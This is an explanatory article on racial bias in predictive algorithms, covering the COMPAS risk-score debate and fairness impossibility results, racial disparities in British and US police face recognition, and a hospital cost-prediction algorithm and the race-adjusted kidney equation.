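Among people whom police did not rearrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those whom police rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. ProPublica also compared people of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and the same rearrest outcome, and found Black defendants 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. That comparison did not adjust for education, employment or most other questionnaire answers, so some of these may have acted as proxies for race.

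Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica left people without a rearrest out of its dataset if it could not follow them for two years, but mistakenly kept people with a rearrest regardless. This inflated the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%, along with the share of people with medium or high scores who were rearrested. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the false positive rate depends only on people without a rearrest and the false negative rate only on people with one.

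### The replies

Northpointe answered that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers outside the company, reached a similar conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, which re-analysed 5,278 of the Black and white defendants. Police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. The program also ranked people about equally well in both groups. If one person who was rearrested and one who was not were randomly chosen from the same group, the rearrested person had the higher score about 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants, compared with 50% for guessing.

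They wrote that they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk tools at sentencing. They supported such tools at certain points in the correctional system and saw them as a way to reduce imprisonment. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which has developed its own risk tool.

Some of their objections are stronger than others. They were right that ProPublica read too much into a borderline statistical result when it said that scores separated high-risk from low-risk people less well among Black defendants. They complained that Northpointe had not built these scales for people awaiting trial, but Broward County was using them on those people. They also objected to combining medium and high scores. When they counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the relative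 gap grew.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. For any group and any cut-off,

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that police rearrest. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom police rearrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

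The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, police will rearrest pN, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. It wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people for each person it flags correctly, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people whom police will not rearrest gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool's flags are correct 60% of the time in two groups, and it misses 35% of the people who are later rearrested in both. The groups differ only in their base rates of rearrest.

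| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People rearrested | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, flagged (65%) | 390 | 312 |
| All flags, if 60% are correct | 650 | 520 |
| Wrong flags | 260 | 208 |
| People not rearrested | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has a higher false positive rate because it has more flags, and therefore more wrong ones, and fewer people who were not rearrested. If the base rates differ, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for both groups can have equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates, but not both, unless it makes no false positives.

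This explains why Broward's error rates had to differ, but not the size of the difference. The real gap in false positive rates, 45% against 23%, is wider than the one in the example because the false negative rates differed too. Chouldechova calculated that the tool could give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping flags equally reliable, only by missing about 70% of the Black defendants whom police later rearrested. In ProPublica's data, it missed 28%. The county could instead give up equal reliability and set a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but that would be disparate treatment, which US law rarely allows.

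Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in 2016 that applies to the scores themselves, without any cut-off. Suppose each score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in both groups. If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the groups cannot have both the same average score among people who reoffend and the same average score among people who do not.

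### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The effect of a high score depends partly on how a court uses it. Chouldechova modelled a simple policy that gives people with high scores the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences were 12 months and zero, then at Broward's false positive rates, defendants who never reoffend would get an average of 5.4 months if they were Black and 2.8 months if they were white. The gap in false positives remained among people charged with minor offences and among people with few prior offences, so serious charges and long criminal records did not account for all of it.

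Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error rates are a poor test of fairness. In a hypothetical case, a judge knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending, which is either 60% or 20%, and detains everyone above 50%. In one group of 100 people, 60 have the higher risk and are detained. Of those 60, 24 would not have reoffended, and 32 of the 40 people released would not have either. The judge therefore detained 24 of the 56 people who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 43%. In another group of 100, only 20 people have the higher risk, and the same calculation gives 8 out of 72, or 11%. The judge knew everyone's risk correctly and applied the same threshold to both groups, but the rates differ because more people in the first group are above it.

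A gap in error rates therefore does not prove that a tool misjudges anyone. But Corbett-Davies and Goel also pointed out that scores can mean the same thing in every group and still discriminate. For example, a lender that scored applicants only by neighbourhood could ignore the incomes of creditworthy Black applicants in poor areas while its scores remained accurate on average. Checking for this requires knowing what information the designer left out, and Northpointe's secrecy makes that difficult.

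In *Bias In, Bias Out*, the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the problem is prediction itself, because any forecast based on an unequal past, whether it comes from software or a judge's intuition, projects that inequality into the future. The choice of fairness measure therefore matters less than what courts do with people who score high, such as whether they detain them or offer them drug treatment.

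### Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime

All of these calculations measure reoffending by rearrest, but many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when US police solved 46% of reported violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one racial group more often, a tool trained to predict rearrest has label bias, much like a health-care algorithm that predicts cost instead of illness.

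Equal rearrest rates at each score can hide different rates of reoffending if police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group. Suppose police rearrest 48 of 100 Black defendants and 48 of 100 white defendants with the same score. If police catch 80% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones, then 60 Black and 80 white defendants actually reoffended. The score looks equally accurate for both groups, but it overstates the risk from Black defendants compared with white ones.

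Arrest data can also be skewed in the opposite direction. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) compared reports of violent crime with arrests in 16 US states and found that the size and direction of the racial gap in arrests depended on the kind of crime. Researchers therefore can't correct the Broward results by assuming that police always catch Black offenders more often.

Policing affects both the inputs to a risk score and the outcome it predicts. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 3% of people in each of two groups will commit a violent crime. A tool flags people using ten risk factors. In the more heavily policed group, more of the people who will not commit violence have these factors on record. More than half of the flags are correct in the less policed group, compared with only 11% in the more heavily policed group. The example shows how policing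 could produce such a gap but does not measure how often it does. Violence is also hard to predict. Only 20% of the Broward defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence were rearrested for a violent crime within two years.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for tools that may be predicting the wrong thing. An auditor measures how well a tool predicts an acceptable outcome and how well it predicts something it should not, such as race. If it does not predict the acceptable outcome clearly better than the other, its developers should reconsider what they are trying to predict. The test requires an acceptable outcome. If arrest records are too distorted to serve as one, a tool could pass a test that uses them and still predict crime poorly.

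### Comparison with untrained people

Even without racial bias, a risk score is worth using only if it predicts better than the alternatives. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with the guesses of volunteers recruited online, who read short descriptions of Broward defendants and guessed whether each would be arrested again within two years. The descriptions gave age, sex and criminal record but not race. The volunteers' pooled guesses were right 67% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time for the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of past convictions did about as well. In ProPublica's data, always predicting no rearrest would be right 55% of the time.

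The volunteers also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, although nobody had told them anyone's race. Age and criminal record are enough to produce a racial gap, so replacing COMPAS with a simpler formula or human judgement would not remove the gap.

The volunteers were told after each guess whether they had been right, feedback that judges rarely get. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that people did worse without this feedback, and that statistical tools outperformed them in conditions closer to a real court. Flores and colleagues cite decades of earlier research in which such tools beat professional judgement. The original experiment is better evidence that COMPAS gains little from its 137 questions than that courts would do better without a tool.

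### Why courts treat sex differently

Courts have been more willing to let risk tools use sex than race. Loomis argued that COMPAS violated his right to due process by using sex. The formula was secret, so the parties could not agree on how it did so. The state replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge the risk of both. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that using sex "promotes accuracy" and benefits both defendants and the justice system. The ruling was narrow because Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee usually at issue in US sex discrimination cases.

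The Broward figures support the court's point about accuracy. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years. The same score therefore meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man, and a judge who did not know this could treat her too harshly. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Using race in the same way to predict rearrest more accurately would tend to raise Black defendants' scores, because at each risk level police rearrested them slightly more often than white defendants. If part of that difference came from policing, the scores would reflect that too. US courts review racial classifications more strictly than distinctions by sex, and a small gain in accuracy would be unlikely to justify using race.

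### COMPAS today and the continuing use of the Broward data

Courts and prisons continued to use COMPAS after 2016. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections said in its 2025 fiscal year reentry report that it uses COMPAS from intake onwards to assess the risk of reoffending, and that the assessment influences enrolment in programmes and the level of supervision. These uses are closer than sentencing to what Northpointe designed COMPAS for.

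Researchers continue to use ProPublica's data, partly because few other public datasets include both scores and outcomes, which is the reason *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives for using them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) analyses 60,789 COMPAS records, but only a third of them are scores for general reoffending. This suggests that the dataset lists about 20,000 assessments three times each, once for each type of score.

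*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) examines whether the Broward County defendants' risk scores would have been different if their race had been different. The answer depends on how an analyst treats earlier offences. If racially uneven policing contributed to a defendant's record, comparing only people with equal records hides part of the effect of race. The study therefore allows for more than one account of how race and criminal record are related.

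Most of the debate has compared Black and white defendants, who make up 85% of the people in ProPublica's two-year data. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants, so a tool could pass every comparison between Black and white defendants and still be unfair to another group.

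## Police face recognition in Britain and the United States

Police use face recognition mainly to identify people in photographs, such as stills from a shop's security camera. The software compares the photograph with a large collection of known faces and lists the people who look most similar. Tests in Britain and the United States have found that some programs wrongly list Black and Asian people much more often than white people. Whether such an error leads to a wrongful arrest depends on how officers act on it.

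### How a face search works

Specialists call the photograph of the unknown person the probe image and the collection of known faces the gallery. The software converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates a similarity score between the probe and every face in the gallery. It then returns the highest-scoring faces as candidates, usually leaving out any below a threshold. A person checks the list and decides whether any candidate is worth investigating. The score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, and 0.8 from one company's software does not mean the same as 0.8 from another's.

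Searching a gallery of faces is more likely to produce a false match than verifying a claimed identity, as a passport gate does when it compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph. A hypothetical program that wrongly matches two different people once in every ten million comparisons would almost never do so at the gate, which makes one comparison per traveller. With the same program, a search of 180,000 faces would return at least one false candidate about 2% of the time, and a search of 19 million faces about 85% of the time. These figures assume that every comparison carries the same risk. In practice, the risk falls mostly on people who resemble the person in the probe image, and they usually share that person's race and sex.

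A search can also miss someone who is in the gallery. Raising the threshold reduces false candidates but increases misses.

British police use face recognition in three ways. In a retrospective search, they look for a suspect after a crime. Live recognition scans passers-by for people on a watchlist. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026. In an officer-initiated search, an officer photographs someone with a phone to check who they are. Retrospective searches are the most widespread, and the best British evidence on racial bias concerns them.

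### The American tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the most influential early study in December 2019. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. In good-quality photographs from visa and immigration applications, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. In American police photographs, false positive rates were highest among American Indians and also elevated among Black and Asian people.

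Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training photographs affect these rates, although NIST did not test this explanation.

Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, but large relative differences remain. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from the software company CaraComp, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure for the top-performing system as of March 2025. The system's false positive rate was 358 times higher among West African women older than 65 than among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. NIST's continuing tests group people by similar regions and age bands. The ratio compares extremes of region, sex and age at once, so only part of it reflects race. Even a very accurate system can have a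 ratio this large. If the lower rate were one in a million, the higher one would be about one in 2,800, which is a small risk at a passport gate but a serious one in a search of millions of faces.

### The test of the British police software

British forces run about 25,000 retrospective searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the system and its testing. The gallery holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. The search software comes from the German company Cognitec. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version in use dates from 2020 and that later versions did better in NIST's tests.

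The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, commissioned an independent test, which the National Physical Laboratory reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest police cadets. They searched for these people in a gallery of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the gallery also contained a photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of these searches.

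The racial differences appeared in another 3,914 searches, for volunteers who were not in the gallery, so any candidate returned was false. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. Black women also had the highest error rates in Gender Shades.

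The table converts the rates at each threshold into the number of searches that return a false candidate, out of 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery. The second column gives the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that find the right person.

| Threshold | Right person found | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
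| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.4 | 40 | 55 | 4 | 99 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 24 | 186 | 237 | 62 | 385 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 116 | 437 | 510 | 268 | 716 |

Each search counts once, however many false candidates it returns.

There is a gap at 0.8 beyond reasonable doubt, but its size is uncertain. Roughly 1,600 of the searches were of white volunteers, so a rate of 0.04% means about one false match. One more or one fewer would greatly change how many times higher the rate for Black people appears to be. The result for Black women comes from 60 volunteers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

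The rates would also differ in police work. The real gallery is about 100 times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike, and it does not contain equal numbers of people from each group. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many stills from security cameras.

A false candidate puts someone in the gallery at risk of becoming a suspect, but does not harm the person in the probe image, who may have committed the crime. Because most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, a high rate of false candidates for Black women mainly endangers other Black women whom police have photographed in custody.

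### The threshold that police raised and lowered

Police chiefs learned about the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to trace what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced racial, sex and age bias. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

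A false candidate counts as a lead until someone rules it out, so the drop from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. If real searches worked the same way, most of the lost results must have been wrong. But blurred images also lower the scores of correct matches, so the forces may have lost many good leads. To settle the question, someone would have to check how many of the lost candidates were the right person, and neither side of the dispute has published such a check.

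A strict threshold creates a racial disparity of its own, in missed matches. At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, but it does not direct police towards an innocent person.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. But the Home Office stated in its summary that, at the threshold police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. Police were therefore probably using a threshold at which the gap was at least as large as at 0.8, although the Home Office said the bias arose only "in a limited set of circumstances". Police do not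 seem to have restored the strict threshold since. CaraComp, citing the police inspectorate, reports that forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

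### Human review and the replacement software

The Home Office's main defence is that the software never decides anything. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. These checks should catch many mistakes, but comparing the faces is harder than it sounds because the software has searched millions of them and selected those that look most like the suspect.

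His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police in England and Wales, reported in November 2026 on how well the checks work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's account of the findings. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence, not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

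Other findings were that users had uploaded blurred probe images and images with several faces, which makes the results less reliable, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. People who no longer belonged in the gallery could therefore still come up as candidates.

Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match. Three months later, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, for a burglary in a city he had never visited. Face recognition software had wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage.

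The second part of the Home Office's defence is a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its testing reports that the algorithm is highly accurate at settings with no significant demographic variation. This helps only if police use those settings. The old software also had a setting that produced no false candidates for any group in the test, and police chiefs abandoned a stricter threshold after a month because it returned too little. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on the test results and monitor the system in use, but that police forces can consider changing the settings later as operational policy.

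The inspectors also criticized the lack of a comprehensive law on police face recognition. A week earlier, the government had announced an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. The watchdog's influence over the threshold will depend mainly on whether it can see the setting and challenge it.

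### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The best-documented wrongful arrests after face recognition searches took place in the United States. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A search had returned an old driving licence photograph of him as the ninth-best match to a still from the shop's camera, and an examiner selected it. Detectives then showed six photographs, including his, to a security contractor, who chose Williams although she had not witnessed the theft and had seen the thief only in the video.

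In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid, a Black man, over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The Louisiana detective had told the judge who issued the warrant that a "credible source" had identified Reid, without mentioning face recognition. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face recognition search had returned a 2015 police photograph of her, and the victim picked the same photograph from a lineup.

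In each case, the software listed an innocent person, as any search of a large gallery sometimes will, and investigators then treated the listing as an identification. Detroit's police chief blamed Woodruff's arrest on poor investigative work, not the technology. The lineups in Detroit were a particularly bad check because a witness may well pick a photograph that the software chose for its resemblance to the culprit, repeating the software's mistake while appearing to confirm the match. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or only on a face search followed by a lineup.

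Better investigation would protect everyone, but if the software misidentifies some groups more often, poor investigation harms those groups more. Suppose officers fail to notice one false match in 20, whatever the suspect's race. At the British test's 0.8 threshold, 20,000 searches for Black women would leave about 100 uncorrected false matches, while 20,000 searches for white women, whose false match rate was 0.1%, would leave about one.

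There is no official count of wrongful arrests following police face searches. In January 2025, the Washington Post identified eight people, seven of them Black, whom US police had wrongfully arrested after such searches. In every case, police had skipped at least one basic step, such as checking an alibi. More cases have come to light since then, and Robert Dillon sued in 2026 over his arrest in Florida. Updating the racial count would require establishing each person's race, which cannot be determined from a name on a lawsuit.

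Seven of the eight people in the Post's count are Black, but that share doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from the software. False matches may be more common for Black people, police may run more searches for Black suspects, and collections of police photographs contain a disproportionate number of Black Americans. Lawsuits and journalists also reveal only some wrongful arrests. Six of the seven Black people in the count are men, whereas in the British test the software returned far more false candidates for Black women than for Black men. American police use other programs, so the comparison proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that the fault measured in the British program explains the American arrests.

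### Whom police choose to scan

A program with equal error rates can still burden one group more if police use it on that group more often. For example, in 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those South Wales Police selected for officer-initiated searches, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the figures from the force and the Guardian published them, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026).

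Relative to population, ethnic minority people were about four times as likely as white people to have their faces scanned. Relative to arrests, they were about 2.6 times as likely. Officers scanned only 271 people, but about 65 of them (24%) were from ethnic minorities, compared with the 30 or so expected from their share of arrests. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

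These searches used NeoFace, a program from the Japanese company NEC. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police web page about a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, reports that the program's performance in officer-initiated searches did not vary between demographic groups. The force may have used a different version in 2025. Suppose, though, that the program was equally accurate for everyone and wrongly matched one in 100 people scanned. In an area with 7,000 ethnic minority residents and 93,000 white ones, 1,000 scans with the South Wales proportions would produce 2.4 false matches among the minority residents and 7.6 among the white ones. A minority resident would be about four times as likely as a white resident to be falsely matched, because officers scanned minority residents at a higher rate. Officers also stop and photograph people whom the software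 matches correctly or does not match at all.

The figures do not show why officers chose these people. In more than half of the scans, police suspected the person of a crime, of being unlawfully at large or of breaking bail conditions. Others involved people who were missing or at risk of harm, so arrests are an imperfect comparison. Uneven policing may also have affected the 11% figure, as with the rearrest data used to test COMPAS. South Wales Police accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it was reviewing its approach.

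Racial disparities in false matches can also come from a combination of software error and police choices about whom to search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated the makeup of the top false candidates from the Cognitec software, at a threshold of 0.7, if police searched for each group in proportion to arrests in England and Wales. White men make up 69% of the arrests in its figures but would be 29% of the false candidates. Asian men make up 7% of arrests but would be 27% of the false candidates, and Black women 1% and 9%. The laboratory also found that changing the mix of people police search for can affect the racial balance of false candidates more than the algorithm's bias does. Replacing the Cognitec software could therefore remove one source of inequality without changing whom police search for, which depends on when officers may run a search and whether anyone checks their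 choices.

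## Health care: an algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Testers found the faults in the British police software by counting its mistakes for each group. A similar check would not have revealed the problem with a program that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help. The program predicted medical spending about equally accurately for Black and white patients, but hospitals used its predictions to judge how much care people needed.

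### What the algorithm was for

Care management programmes give patients with complex health problems extra support, such as a dedicated nurse and more primary care appointments. Because this support is expensive, health systems use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The paper did not name the company behind the algorithm, but Healthcare Finance News identified the company as Optum.

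The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

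Predicting cost was reasonable because insurance claims record it precisely, sicker people usually cost more, and the programmes aim partly to save money. It was also standard practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal cost, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

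Black patients' bills were close to what the algorithm predicted. Among patients with mid-range scores, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A company that checked its forecasts against actual spending would have found little difference in accuracy by race.

Both results are possible because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The overall averages obscure this gap because Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients, and their care cost 12% more.

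Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and that some Black patients distrust the health system or receive worse treatment from doctors. Consistent with these explanations, Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which people often need after a disease has gone untreated. The study did not measure how much each cause contributed.

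### How label bias works

This invented example shows how an accurate forecast can keep someone from getting help. Two patients have the same five chronic conditions, equally severe. Patient A, who is white, lives near a hospital and sees several specialists. Patient B, who is Black, lives two bus rides away and can't easily leave work, so she skips many appointments.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
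|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 5 | 5 |
| Spending last year | $9,000 | $5,500 |
| Predicted spending next year | $9,400 | $5,800 |
| Selected, if the cut-off is $8,000 | Yes | No |
| Actual spending next year | $9,300 | $5,900 |

The developers train the model on thousands of past patients, each labelled with the amount that insurers later spent. The model correctly learns that people with few appointments and prescriptions tend to have low bills the next year, so it gives patient B a lower score than patient A. The hospital treats the score as a measure of need and offers the nurse to patient A. A year later, both forecasts are accurate to within $100, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Patient B's low spending then enters the data for the next version of the model.

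Patient B could still qualify, but only by becoming ill enough to cost as much as patient A. Black patients at the real cut-off therefore had, on average, one more chronic condition than White patients. More data would not fix this, because it would only make the forecast of patient B's spending more precise. The fault is in the label, much as it is when a criminal risk score uses rearrest to measure crime. The researchers could compare the health score with actual illness because the hospital also held diagnoses and laboratory results, whereas courts have no similar record of the crimes that police never solve.

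### Changing what the algorithm predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to measure the effect on selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure comes from a simulation that used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict. The simulation also brought in only Black patients from below the cut-off, not white patients who were equally ill. The figure therefore doesn't show what a fair algorithm would achieve, although journalists and researchers often quote it that way.

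A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again excluding race. The models differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
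|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked as highest-risk. The illness model was worse at identifying expensive patients, but the patients it ranked highest had almost as much avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. Since care management works mainly by preventing emergencies, a hospital would lose little by switching.

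The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect label too. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records, so people who rarely see doctors may look healthier than they are. A model trained on diagnoses could still underestimate patient B's needs, though probably by less than one trained on spending.

The choice of inputs also matters when the label is flawed. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that more information does not always improve a prediction. For example, knowing how far patients live from a clinic could improve a forecast of spending, since people who live far away make fewer visits. But if they are at least as ill as everyone else, including distance makes the score a worse guide to need.

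Doctors were supposed to check the algorithm, but they corrected little of its bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, offers a likely reason. Clinicians see one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well a system works across a population.

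### What has changed since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis, and the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then planned to develop the new approach for a future version.

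*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a measure that developers can use to catch the problem before they choose a label. It is based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed clearly between Black and white people when the label was cost, but there was no statistically significant difference when the label was chronic conditions.

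How much hospitals have changed is less clear. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from KFF, a US health policy organization. A main point of the discussion was that the fairness of an AI system depends on the context of its data, however precisely it analyses them. In another episode, *AI: Show Me the Outcomes* (2026), Toyin Ajayi, who runs the care provider Cityblock Health, estimated that about 60% of investment in health care AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment, which adjusts insurers' payments for how ill their members are. Cost predictions are appropriate for setting payments, but the danger is that a hospital may reuse them to decide who gets care, as patient B's hospital did.

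### The kidney equation, which included race on purpose

Some medical formulas, by contrast, use the patient's race as an input. The best-known example estimates how well the kidneys work from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. A high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. The result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is roughly the number of millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute.

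A clinician told HCPLive (2026) that the race adjustment came from studies in which people who identified as Black had higher creatinine levels. The equations therefore gave Black patients a higher eGFR for the same blood test result. According to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026), the increase was about 16% to 21%. The full increase applied to anyone recorded as Black, whatever their build or ancestry.

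This could delay a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time once their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient of the same age and sex have the same blood test result, and the equation gives the white patient an eGFR of 18. With a 16% increase, the Black patient's eGFR is 20.9, so only the white patient can start accumulating waiting time. The adjustment was disparate treatment in form, although the equation's designers intended it to make the estimates more accurate.

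Kidney specialists introduced a version of the equation without race in 2021, and the national transplant network phased out the old one in 2022. From 2023, the network also required transplant programmes to find Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the waiting time they had lost, a rare case of compensation for people harmed by a faulty formula.

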